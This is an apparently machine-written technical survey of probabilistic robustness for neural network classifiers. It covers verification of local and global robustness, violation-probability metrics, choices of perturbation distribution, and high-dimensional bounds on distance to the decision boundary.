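# Probabilistic robustness of neural networks: requiring that most perturbations, rather than all, leave a prediction unchanged

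## Robustness around one input and across all inputs

A neural network is probabilistically robust when small random changes to an input leave its output unchanged, apart from a small share of failures that its users have agreed to accept. The idea grew out of two stricter requirements. Local robustness rules out every failure near one chosen input, and global robustness rules out every failure near every input. Researchers have written a good deal of software to check both, and the difficulties they met explain why someone would accept the weaker probabilistic requirement.

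### Classifiers, perturbations and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function. It takes an input $x$, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and returns one score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$. The predicted class, $F(x)$, is the class with the highest score. Most classifiers also put their scores through the softmax function,

$$\mathrm{softmax}_i(f(x)) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

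which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. The largest of these numbers is the network's prediction confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(x)$. It is the network's own figure, and a prediction with confidence 0.9 need not be right nine times in ten.

A perturbation turns an input $x$ into an altered copy $x'$, and the perturbation radius $r$ is the largest distance $\|x-x'\|$ that the robustness requirement covers. A common choice of distance is the maximum norm, the largest change in any single coordinate. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, two images within distance 1/255 of each other differ by at most one brightness level at each pixel. Some harmless-looking changes are large by this measure, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, also treat brightening an image, shifting it or blacking out a patch as perturbations, each with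 its own range.

An adversarial example is an input that the network gets wrong, within radius $r$ of one it gets right. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering that neural networks have such inputs, and list later methods for finding them. The fast gradient sign method computes how the network's error changes with each input coordinate, then moves every coordinate one step in the direction that raises the error. Projected gradient descent repeats this with smaller steps and moves the result back inside the radius whenever it leaves.

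Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation a search can find. The search can miss failures, so this figure tends to overestimate the true share of robust inputs. Proofs tend to underestimate it, because the faster verification programs fail to certify some robust inputs. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) therefore treats the true share as lying within an interval, which better verification narrows.

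The same searches serve to train networks. In adversarial training, the program looks for the most damaging perturbation of each training example and then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss $L$ (the training error) on that perturbed copy:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the search, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the search results, with the loss averaged over examples $x$ with labels $y$. The method works on large networks, but Blohm and colleagues point out that it gives no guarantee about a new input.

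### One run or two

A guarantee needs a formula. A classifier is locally robust at $x$, with radius $r$, if

$$\forall x':\quad \|x-x'\|\le r \implies F(x')=F(x).$$

Read aloud: for every input $x'$, if $x'$ lies within distance $r$ of $x$, then $x'$ gets the same class as $x$. The input $x$ stays fixed throughout. Global robustness lets it vary too:

$$\forall x\ \forall x':\quad \|x-x'\|\le r \implies F(x')=F(x).$$

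Read aloud: whichever two inputs one picks, if they lie within distance $r$ of each other, they get the same class.

The extra quantifier changes what kind of property robustness is. To check local robustness at a photograph of a dog, one runs the network on the photograph, notes the answer "dog", and can then judge every other run by itself, because any run that starts inside the ball around the photograph must also end in "dog". The global formula has no fixed answer to compare with. A run that ends in "cat" is evidence of failure only when paired with a second run that started close by and ended in a different answer. Computer scientists call a requirement that relates several runs of one program a hyperproperty. Global robustness is a 2-safety property, meaning a hyperproperty that one bad pair of runs is enough to refute.

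Most verification tools handle single runs only. The standard way round this, which both Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, and Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, adopt, is to place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network:

$$g(x,x') = (f(x),f(x')).$$

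The new network $g$ takes both inputs at once, runs $f$ on each separately and returns both sets of scores. Global robustness of $f$ then means that in every single run of $g$ where the two halves of the input lie within $r$ of each other, the two halves of the output have their highest score in the same place. A verifier can check this in the usual way, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes as a search for a counterexample. A counterexample here is a pair with $\|x-x'\|\le r$ and $F(x)\ne F(x')$. If the verifier shows that no such pair exists, it has proved the property.

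The trick is general, but it doubles the number of inputs and neurons, and the time an exact method needs can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU neurons (units that pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero). Faster methods compute, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's values. When applied to each copy of the network separately, these methods don't use the helpful fact that the two inputs are close together.

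*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) illustrates the problem on a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output. For $r=0.1$, the true difference between the two copies' outputs lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Splitting the network into smaller pieces and bounding each copy separately gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5. The same technique gives −0.3 to 0.3 if it also tracks the difference between corresponding neurons in the two copies. Most later progress on global checks builds on tracking this difference.

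### Why both requirements disappoint

A proof of local robustness at one photograph of a stop sign covers only that photograph and the ball around it, and the camera's next frame may fall outside it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that no finite set of such balls will realistically cover a space with thousands of dimensions, and that proving robustness in some balls implies nothing about the others. Mangal and colleagues add that there is no principled rule for choosing which inputs to check, so people choose them ad hoc. A system could check each input as it arrives, but Wang and colleagues consider this too slow for most practical systems. Such checks also cannot show that a vehicle will avoid a collision over the next three seconds, because the inputs for those seconds do not exist yet.

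Global robustness would settle all this, but it fails for a more basic reason, because it can force a classifier to give every input the same class. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1 and $F$ is globally robust with some radius $r>0$, however small. The points $0, r, 2r, \dots$ up to 1 all have the same class, since each lies within $r$ of the one before. Every other input lies within $r$ of one of these points, so it has that class too.

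The same argument works in any number of dimensions. If the input space is connected, meaning that it is not split into separate pieces, a chain of steps no longer than $r$ links any two inputs. The class cannot change at any step, so the classifier must assign every input the same class. This also holds when images are stored in whole brightness levels, provided $r$ is at least one level.

A perfect classifier can fail this requirement. Suppose the true class is A below 0.5 and B from 0.5 upwards, and the network has learned exactly that. For any $r$ up to 1, the inputs $0.5-r/4$ and $0.5+r/4$ are only $r/2$ apart, but the network correctly gives them different classes. Better training cannot fix this, because the network already makes no errors.

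The argument does not rule out robustness at all the inputs anyone cares about. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that if a classifier is locally robust with radius $r$ at two inputs that it classifies differently, those inputs are more than $2r$ apart. (Otherwise their midpoint would lie in both balls and would have to be given both classes.) If real photographs of cats and dogs are that far apart, a network can be locally robust at every one of them. It will still violate the global formula at some mixtures of cat and dog photographs, but no camera will produce those images.

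### Excusing the inputs near a boundary

One repair keeps the word "all" and excuses the network near its boundaries. Leino and colleagues give the classifier an additional output, $\bot$, for "no answer", and require only that two inputs within $r$ of each other never get two different real answers. Their construction uses a Lipschitz constant $K_i$ for each score, a bound on how much score $i$ can change per unit of distance. If class $j$ has the top score at $x$, then within distance $r$ that score can fall by at most $K_j r$, and a rival score $i$ can rise by at most $K_i r$. So the network computes

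$$y_\bot=\max_{i\neq j}\big\{f_i(x)+(K_i+K_j)\,r\big\}$$

and answers $j$ only if $f_j(x)$ exceeds $y_\bot$. Every answer then comes with a proof of local robustness. Running the test with $r/2$ in place of $r$ gives global robustness with radius $r$, again by the midpoint: it lies within $r/2$ of both inputs, so both must share its class.

A network that never answers also meets this definition, so a method should be judged by how often its network answers correctly. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Leino and colleagues reached 63% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. This was several percentage points better than earlier methods, though an ordinary network classifies nearly every digit correctly. Certification takes almost no computation once training is over, and the method scaled to Tiny-ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. However, the network has to be trained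 for it, because ordinary networks have Lipschitz bounds so large that they would hardly ever answer.

For a network that already exists, Athavale and colleagues use its prediction confidence instead, with a threshold $\kappa$:

$$\forall x\ \forall x':\quad \|x-x'\|\le r\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{conf}(x)>\kappa \implies F(x')=F(x).$$

The formula requires that no input near a confident prediction get a different class. Confidence is normally low at a decision boundary, so the formula excludes the pairs that violated the strict version. On a small network trained to rate credit risk, their tool found counterexamples for confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the gap between the top two scores and compute the smallest gap above which a given perturbation never changes the class.

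Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), a group with several of the same members, proposed a weaker version in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. They count a pair as a failure only if the confidence of *both* predictions exceeds $\kappa$, reasoning that a system can pass a low-confidence answer to a person. In their one-dimensional example, a network has the scores $x$ and 0, so its boundary is at $x=0$. With $\kappa=0.75$, its predictions become confident at a distance of $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ on either side. Confident predictions of different classes are therefore at least 2.2 apart, and the two-sided property holds for $r=1.5$. The one-sided property fails because the confident input 1.1 has the neighbour −0.4 across the boundary.

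Another way to make the global requirement satisfiable is to drop classes and bound how far an output may move when the input moves by at most $r$. This is a natural requirement for a controller whose output is a steering angle or an acceleration. For a classifier it is a poor substitute, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object, because a tiny movement changes the class when two scores are nearly tied. The bound is easier to check, though. Wang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 5,000 neurons in five hours, while exact methods could not get beyond 64 neurons in a day. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*, moved the calculation to graphics processors, and Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, added a way of splitting hard cases into easier ones.

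| Work | Property | Network size | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athavale and colleagues, 2024 | Same class near a confident prediction | Up to 50 neurons | Tabular records |
| Athavale and colleagues, 2026 | Same class, with one or both predictions confident | Up to 500 ReLU neurons, 561 inputs | Mostly the full normalised range |
| Wang and colleagues, first method | Bounded output change | Over 5,000 neurons | Full input domain |
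| Wang and colleagues, graphics-processor version | Bounded output change | 1,400 to over 10,000 hidden neurons | Full input domain |
| Fukuda and colleagues | Bounded output change | 305 to 9,518 neurons | Operating ranges, or a small box around one image |

In the last row, the "global" region that Fukuda and colleagues used for image networks reaches only 2 to 12 brightness levels out of 256 from a single seed image, which is closer to a local check than the name suggests. Even with so small a region, the combined method settled only 42 of 117 traffic-sign problems within time limits of up to two hours. Local verification can handle much larger networks, although it is also NP-complete for the most popular architectures. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), it becomes difficult at a few million neurons.

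Network size is also only a rough guide to how hard verification is. In the 2026 experiments of Athavale and colleagues, the one-sided proof for $r=0.001$ and $\kappa=0.7$ took 1.4 seconds on a 500-neuron network that recognises human activities from wearable sensors. At the same settings, the proof attempt for an 80-neuron particle classifier timed out after two hours. The activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier. With $r=0.01$, or 1/200 of each sensor's range, the two-sided property held for this network at $\kappa=0.9$ and had a counterexample at $\kappa=0.6$.

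Such a proof also guarantees nothing if no input in the region reaches confidence $\kappa$, because the formula is then trivially true. Athavale and colleagues looked for sufficiently confident inputs and found them for every benchmark except an aircraft collision-avoidance network. The formulas also still cover every input the format permits, so a confident mistake on pure noise counts as much as one on an image of a stop sign. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen would prefer to restrict theirs to meaningful inputs, but that requires a formal definition of a meaningful input, which is generally unavailable.

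### From "all" to "most"

A probability distribution describes meaningful inputs less precisely than a formal description would, but it can be sampled. Mangal and colleagues (2019) argued that, without an attacker, a failure at a very unlikely input may be acceptable. They therefore required robustness not for all pairs of close inputs, but for pairs whose total probability is at least some level just below one. Blohm and colleagues later relaxed the confidence-threshold property similarly and checked it by sampling. The boundary argument no longer applies, because a classifier may have boundaries as long as close pairs rarely fall on opposite sides of them. Unlike a worst-case guarantee, this approach requires specifying how likely each input or perturbation is.

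Other fields had relaxed worst-case requirements in a similar way long before. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance-constrained optimisation in the 1950s. Under this approach, a plan for a reservoir, for example, must meet its constraints with a probability the planner sets, rather than in every possible year. In the early 2000s, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed smoothed analysis to study algorithms such as the simplex method, which is fast in practice but extremely slow on a few contrived inputs. Smoothed analysis computes the expected running time after a little random noise is added to an input chosen by an adversary. Requiring that most perturbations of every input be harmless likewise combines the worst case over inputs with an average over perturbations.

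## Definitions that allow a small share of failures

Global robustness requires that, for all inputs, all perturbations leave the input's prediction unchanged. A weaker definition can replace either "all" with "most", or both. Proposed definitions differ mainly in which "all" they replace and how they measure "most".

### Two places for the word "most"

Measuring "most" takes two probability distributions. The data distribution $D$ describes which inputs turn up. The perturbation distribution $Q_x$ describes how chance alters one input $x$, for example by adding noise drawn uniformly from within radius $r$. The violation probability of $x$ is then the share of its perturbations that change the prediction:

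$$p(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim Q_x}\big[F(x')\neq F(x)\big].$$

The user sets two limits. The tolerance $\rho$ is the largest violation probability acceptable at one input, and the exception share $\alpha$ is the largest share of inputs that may fail the requirement. With $B_r(x)$ for the set of inputs within distance $r$ of $x$, there are four combinations:

| | All inputs | Most inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **All perturbations** | $F(x')=F(x)$ for every $x$ and every $x'\in B_r(x)$ | $\Pr_{x\sim D}[F(x')\neq F(x)\text{ for some }x'\in B_r(x)]\le\alpha$ |
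| **Most perturbations** | $p(x)\le\rho$ for every $x$ | $\Pr_{x\sim D}[p(x)>\rho]\le\alpha$ |

"All" in both places is global robustness. Covering all perturbations of most inputs is the idea behind adversarial accuracy.

Even if the requirement lets a share $\rho$ below one half of uniformly distributed perturbations change the class, a classifier that meets it at every point of a connected input space must give every input the same class, just as under global robustness. On a continuous path from an input of class A to an input of class B, the share of perturbations that land in class A starts at $1-\rho$ or more and ends at $\rho$ or less. This share changes continuously, so at some point on the path it is exactly one half. The input there differs in class from at least half of its own perturbations, which violates the requirement. The requirement is therefore useful only for a chosen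 list of inputs, such as a test set.

Allowing exceptions among both inputs and perturbations removes this obstacle, because inputs near a decision boundary can count as exceptions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use this form in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that a typical network cannot meet even a definition that covers all perturbations of most inputs, so they also allow some perturbations of each input to change the prediction.

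### The violation probability at one input

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) introduced the quantity $p(x)$ in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They objected that verification gives only a yes-or-no answer. A network that recognises objects in front of a car will almost certainly have some adversarial examples, so a verifier that succeeds will only report that the network isn't robust, when the manufacturer needs to know how far from robust it is.

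Their definition needs a network, a distribution over inputs and a property function $s$, which is zero or positive exactly when the network breaks the required behaviour. For a classifier that assigns class $c$ to the original input, the property function compares the best rival score with the score of $c$:

$$s(x')=\max_{i\neq c} f_i(x')-f_c(x'),\qquad p(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim Q_x}\big[s(x')\ge 0\big].$$

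Property functions can also describe other kinds of failure. Webb and colleagues include an example of a network that advises an unmanned aircraft how to steer away from a second aircraft. The requirement concerns which advice would lead to a collision, and the distribution covers a range of positions and speeds instead of a small ball around one input.

For uniform noise and an ordinary network, $p(x)=0$ implies local robustness except possibly at exact ties, where the failing perturbations can have probability zero. The scores vary continuously, so if one perturbation gives a rival class a strictly higher score, all perturbations close enough to it do the same, and together they have a probability above zero. That probability may be extremely small, though, and a tolerance of $\rho=0.01$ allows such failures along with much more common ones.

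### A threshold or an average

There are two common ways to get from $p(x)$ at single inputs to a figure for the whole network. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use a threshold. An input fails only if its violation probability exceeds $\rho$, and the network's score is the share of inputs that pass:

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[p(x)\le\rho\big].$$

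They also extend the idea from right-or-wrong answers to graded losses, with conditional value at risk as a substitute that is easier to optimise.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, take the average instead, and call it the total statistical robustness metric:

$$a=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[p(x)\big].$$

This is the failure rate on randomly drawn inputs, each perturbed once at random. The argument for this measure uses a medical example. Suppose one network resists every perturbation on 80% of scans but often fails under random noise on the other 20%, while a second network withstands 95% of random perturbations overall. The first may have higher adversarial accuracy. But if it fails half the time on that 20%, it misdiagnoses 10% of noisy scans, compared with 5% for the second.

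An average violation probability does not show how failures are distributed across inputs. Two networks could both average 0.1%, even if one fails on 0.1% of the perturbations of every input and the other fails on every perturbation of one input in a thousand and never on the rest.

| | Failures spread evenly | Failures on one input in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation probability $a$ | 0.1% | 0.1% |
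| Inputs above tolerance $\rho=1\%$ | None | 0.1% |
| Inputs above tolerance $\rho=0.05\%$ | All | 0.1% |
| Inputs with no failing perturbation | None | 99.9% |
| Chance that two perturbed copies of a random input both fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the perturbation is camera noise and the system can take a second picture, the network with evenly spread failures is much safer, since a second failure in a row is very unlikely. Against an attacker who can search for the worst perturbation, that network has no safe inputs, while the other is safe on 999 inputs in 1,000. The threshold does distinguish the two networks, but which one scores better depends on $\rho$.

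The average still limits what a threshold can show. Let $u$ be the share of inputs with $p(x)>\rho$. These inputs alone contribute at least $\rho u$ to the average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero. So $a\ge\rho u$, which gives

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[p(x)>\rho\big]\le\frac{a}{\rho}.$$

By Markov's inequality, an average violation probability of 0.1% allows at most 10% of inputs to have violation probabilities above a tolerance of 1%. A network can come arbitrarily close to that limit by having violation probabilities just over 1% on just under 10% of inputs. The average $a$ alone guarantees that at most a share $\alpha$ of inputs exceeds the tolerance $\rho$ only if $a\le\alpha\rho$. For $\alpha=\rho=1\%$, the average can be at most one failure in 10,000. When $\rho$ is no larger than $a$, the bound $a/\rho$ is at least 100% and therefore uninformative.

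There is also a bound in the other direction. Inputs within tolerance contribute at most $\rho$ each and the rest at most 1 each, so

$$a\le\rho(1-u)+u.$$

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, use both inequalities to turn thresholded test results into bounds on the average. They prefer to report the average, which they call "tower robustness" and define for uniform noise. They object to thresholds because $\rho$ needs its own justification, scores with different tolerances are hard to compare, and anyone can improve a score by choosing a larger $\rho$. These objections are correct, but the two imaginary networks would have the same tower robustness.

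The cumulative robustness curve of Li and colleagues avoids having to choose. It plots $R(t)=\Pr_{x\sim D}[p(x)\le t]$ for every tolerance $t$ at once, and the average is the area above it:

$$a=\int_0^1\big(1-R(t)\big)\,dt.$$

The curve jumps from 0 to 1 at $t=0.001$ for the network with evenly spread failures, and stays at 0.999 until $t=1$ for the other network. The area above the curve is 0.001 in both cases.

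These summaries can differ widely on a real network. Robey and colleagues used standard training to build a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it on images with perturbations drawn uniformly with $r=8/255$. The classifier was right on 94.38% of unaltered images and 91.31% of perturbed ones. ProbAcc was 86.35% at $\rho=0.1$, 84.20% at $\rho=0.05$ and 79.17% at $\rho=0.01$, while adversarial accuracy was 1.25%. Markov's inequality gives a loose bound here. With an average failure rate of 8.69%, it implies that at most 87% of images have a failure rate above 0.1, but the actual share was under 14%.

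### Unchanged predictions and correct predictions

Those CIFAR-10 figures count a perturbation as a failure if the network gives the wrong answer. The formula for $p(x)$ above counts it as a failure if the network gives a *different* answer. Papers on probabilistic robustness use both versions, often under the same name. With $c(x)$ for the true class of $x$, there are three possible requirements for a perturbed input $x'$:

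- the prediction is unchanged, $F(x')=F(x)$;
- the prediction matches the true class of the original input, $F(x')=c(x)$;
- the prediction matches the true class of the perturbed input, $F(x')=c(x')$.

Webb and colleagues check whether predictions stay unchanged, while Robey and colleagues and Wang, Webb and Rainforth check whether they match the original input's true class. Zhao's 2025 overview, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines total statistical robustness by unchanged predictions, although the metric's original definition compares each prediction with the true class.

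The most natural requirement is that the network predict the true class of the perturbed input, but this can rarely be checked because nobody has labelled the perturbed inputs. The difference between this test and the other two hardly matters for small perturbations, which seldom change the true class, but it matters for large ones. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, but a network that still answers "6" passes both of the other tests.

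Wang, Webb and Rainforth point out that a network that always makes the same incorrect prediction perfectly passes a test that only requires predictions to stay unchanged. However, this test needs no labels, so one can run it on any input. A test that requires the correct class needs a label for each original input, but a single run of the network on a perturbed input is enough to expose a failure, because the prediction is compared with the label instead of the prediction on the original.

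The two versions of $p(x)$ are equal when the network classifies the original input correctly and differ by at most 1 when it doesn't, so their averages differ by at most the ordinary error rate. That difference can still be large. For example, a network with a 5% error rate might have an average violation probability of 0.1% in one version and 5% in the other.

The correct-class version also has a flaw when combined with a threshold, as Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) showed in *It begins with a boundary*. Picture a region that a network rightly assigns to class B, and a thin spike of class A that reaches into it and ends on a data point of class B. The network misclassifies that point. But the spike takes up so little volume that nearly all perturbations of the point get the right class, so its violation probability is below $\rho$ and the definition counts the point as a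 success. Their repair is to count an input as failed if

$$F(x)\neq c(x)\quad\text{or}\quad \Pr_{x'\sim Q_x}\big[F(x')\neq c(x)\big]>\rho.$$

The spike is an extreme example, but milder cases occur in practice. One of the adversarially trained networks that Robey and colleagues tested on photographs of house numbers correctly classified 80.69% of the unaltered images and 85.55% of randomly perturbed ones. It must therefore have been right on at least a quarter of the perturbed copies of images it misclassified when unaltered, even if it was right on every copy of the others.

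### Pairs of real inputs

All the definitions so far start from an input and then perturb it. Mangal and colleagues instead draw both members of a pair from the data distribution, and look only at pairs that happen to be close:

$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\Big[\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le k\,\|x'-x\|\ \Big|\ \|x'-x\|\le r\Big]\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The condition requires that, for all but a share $\alpha$ of random pairs of inputs at most $r$ apart, the outputs differ by at most $k$ times as much as the inputs do. It compares two runs of the network, as global robustness does. Like the output bounds for controllers, it limits how much the scores change without requiring the same predicted class.

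The condition does not require anyone to invent a perturbation distribution, because both members of every pair are inputs that could occur in the world. However, close pairs may be extremely rare. Two photographs taken independently will almost never agree to within a few brightness levels at every pixel, so the condition concerns a tiny and perhaps peculiar part of the data, such as near-duplicates. It also gives extra weight to crowded parts of the data, because an input with ten times as many close neighbours appears in ten times as many close pairs. The average $a$ instead weights each input by how often it occurs.

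When the data distribution is unknown, Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution. Li and colleagues warn against the simplest choice, a uniform distribution over the whole input space, because most of its samples are meaningless. They instead use a probabilistic program, a small generative model that takes a class label, draws random values for the parts of an object and assembles a new example. Experts can encode their knowledge of the class in the program, and it can generate as many inputs as a test needs. The guarantee covers the inputs that the program generates, which may differ from those a deployed network receives.

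### Choosing the perturbation distribution

The same network can have a violation probability near zero under one perturbation distribution and a large one under another. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested ResNet-18, a common image network, on pictures of colorectal tissue in nine classes. It classified 90.68% of the clean pictures correctly, but only 77.03% under changes in colour saturation, 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. A single "probabilistic robustness" score for this network would therefore mean little without the name of the perturbation. The larger ResNet-50 did better under defocus, at 72.32%, but no better under changes in saturation.

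Most research has used random noise as the perturbation. Of the 15 papers in Zhao's table, 12 add noise within a radius, two study semantic changes such as rotation and shifting, and one alters characters in text. Semantic changes need their own distribution, for example over rotation angles.

The radius of the noise also matters. Wang, Webb and Rainforth tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 92.9% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 89.4% under uniform noise with $r=0.157$ (about 8/255 of the brightness range on their scale) and to 57.6% with $r=0.5$.

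A low violation probability at one radius does not guarantee a low one at smaller radii, whereas a proof of local robustness covers all smaller radii. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the perturbations that change every value by less than $r/2$ make up only $2^{-3072}$ of the volume of all perturbations allowed at radius $r$, or about one part in $10^{925}$. A network could fail on nearly all of these smaller perturbations and still have a negligible violation probability at radius $r$. Real networks usually do better under smaller noise, but the definition doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be measured.

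More generally, if no perturbation is more than $M$ times as likely in reality as under the tested distribution, the real violation probability is at most $M$ times the measured one. For two distributions over a handful of rotation angles, $M$ may be 2 or 3, and the bound is useful. If the test uses uniform noise at radius $r$ in 3072 dimensions and the real noise is uniform at half that radius, $M$ is $2^{3072}$. If the real perturbations include some that the test could never produce, no finite $M$ exists.

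Wang, Webb and Rainforth recommend choosing a distribution that gives some weight to every perturbation that matters. It need not accurately model the perturbations that will occur, since they consider such a model infeasible to find. They suggest a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Cauchy when occasional large disturbances are a concern, and random rotations for images that may arrive at any angle. In support, they report that a network they trained with Cauchy noise coped reasonably well with uniform noise. But both are types of noise, so the result gives little reason to expect the same network to cope with motion blur.

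### When the distribution is unknown

A cautious alternative is to consider many distributions and report the worst result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, a paper first posted in November 2025, define the largest violation probability over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of allowed distributions:

$$\bar p(x)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\ \Pr_{x'\sim Q_x}\big[F(x')\neq c(x)\big].$$

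They report the complement, the lowest share of perturbations that leave the prediction correct. This share is at most the share under any single distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ and at least the adversarial robustness, because an input that no perturbation can break is safe under every distribution. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains all distributions within the radius, one of them puts all its weight on the worst perturbation, and the definition becomes adversarial robustness. So the user still has to choose a set of distributions.

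The search for a bad distribution uses a small network that outputs the parameters of a Gaussian mixture, a weighted blend of several bell curves. The program draws a coarse pattern from the mixture, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and limits it to the allowed radius. Training adjusts the mixture to make its patterns cause as many errors as possible.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $r=16/255$, counting only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, 97.21% of uniform perturbations and 95.28% of Gaussian ones were harmless. At the same radius, 76.29% of perturbations from the learned distribution were harmless, so the violation probability was almost 24%, compared with under 3% for uniform perturbations. Projected gradient descent left only 3.10% of the images correctly classified, and AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, left none.

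The search comes in four versions, which differ in what the distribution may depend on. It can be the same for every image, or vary with the true class, with the image or with both. The figures are shares of harmless perturbations, for the same network:

| Perturbation distribution | $r=4/255$ | $r=8/255$ | $r=16/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |
| Learned, same for all images | 97.51% | 91.10% | 73.25% |
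| Learned, varies with class | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
| Learned, varies with image | 98.67% | 95.01% | 84.17% |
| Learned, varies with both | 96.77% | 90.98% | 76.27% |

The search evidently did not find the worst distribution when the distribution could vary with both class and image. Such a distribution can always ignore the image, so its true minimum robustness cannot be higher than the minimum for class alone. Yet the search found 76.27% for class and image together and 64.88% for class alone. The headline figure of 76.29%, which comes from the version that varies with both, is therefore too optimistic by at least 11 percentage points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that more dependence consistently gives more conservative values, but the results in the table contradict this. A learned distribution gives only an upper bound on the worst-case robustness, not the lower bound that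 the definition is meant to provide.

Even so, the search is useful for comparing networks. Among the four networks tested on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 ranks first and ResNet-50 third under uniform noise. Under the learned distributions the two swap places, with ResNet-50 at 86.84% and ResNet-18 at 76.29%.

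## Mathematical results on how close the nearest failure can be

A violation probability measures what fraction of perturbations fail, but not how far the failures are from the original input. If 1% of the perturbations of a photograph change its prediction, they may lie at the edge of the perturbation ball or right beside the photograph. Worst-case robustness depends on the distance to the nearest failure, which in high dimensions can be very short even when almost every random perturbation is harmless.

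### The calculation for a flat boundary

A linear classifier with two classes picks the class by the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, so its decision boundary is flat. Suppose an input $x$ lies at Euclidean distance $t$ from the boundary, and the perturbations $\delta$ are uniform in a Euclidean ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions. We can rotate the coordinate axes so that the first one points straight at the boundary. A perturbation then changes the class exactly when its first coordinate $\delta_1$ exceeds $t$.

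How large does a single coordinate get? The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to at most $r^2$, and by symmetry each has the same average. That average is $r^2/(d+2)$, so $\delta_1$ has a spread of about $r/\sqrt d$. For large $d$ it also follows a bell curve closely. With $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, this gives

$$p(x)\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\sqrt d}{r}\right),\qquad t\approx\frac{r}{\sqrt d}\;\Phi^{-1}\big(1-p(x)\big).$$

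A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $d=3{,}072$, so the spread is $0.018r$. If 99% of perturbations leave the prediction unchanged, the boundary is 2.33 spreads away, or about $0.04r$. If all but one in a billion leave it unchanged, the boundary is 6 spreads away, or about $0.11r$.

| Violation probability | $d=3$ | $d=3{,}072$ | $d=150{,}528$ (224 by 224 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $0.88r$ | $0.042r$ | $0.006r$ |
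| 1 in a million | $0.999r$ | $0.086r$ | $0.012r$ |
| 1 in a billion | $0.99996r$ | $0.108r$ | $0.015r$ |

In three dimensions, rare failures are far away, as intuition suggests. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly every random perturbation has almost the full length $r$, but that length is spread over thousands of directions, so the perturbation moves the input very little toward the boundary. Making random failures rarer also adds little distance. Doubling the distance to the boundary from $0.042r$ requires the violation probability to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

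If distance instead means the largest change at any pixel, and the noise alters every pixel value independently by up to $r$, the answer depends on how evenly the classifier's weights are spread. With weights of equal size on all 3,072 values, a violation probability of 1% means the nearest failure is at distance $0.024r$, which for $r=8/255$ is about a fifth of one brightness level. For a classifier that uses only one of the values, the distance is $0.98r$, because noise in the other values has no effect. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* that, for this kind of noise, the radius at which a given share of perturbations fails exceeds the smallest harmful perturbation by a factor of order $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. This factor is $\sqrt d$ for equal weights, 1 for a single value, and about $0.8\sqrt d$ for weights that point in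 a random direction.

### How well the flat model fits neural networks

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula is at best an approximation for them. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that it still holds, up to constants, if the boundary's curvature is small enough. They measure curvature by the size of the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point.

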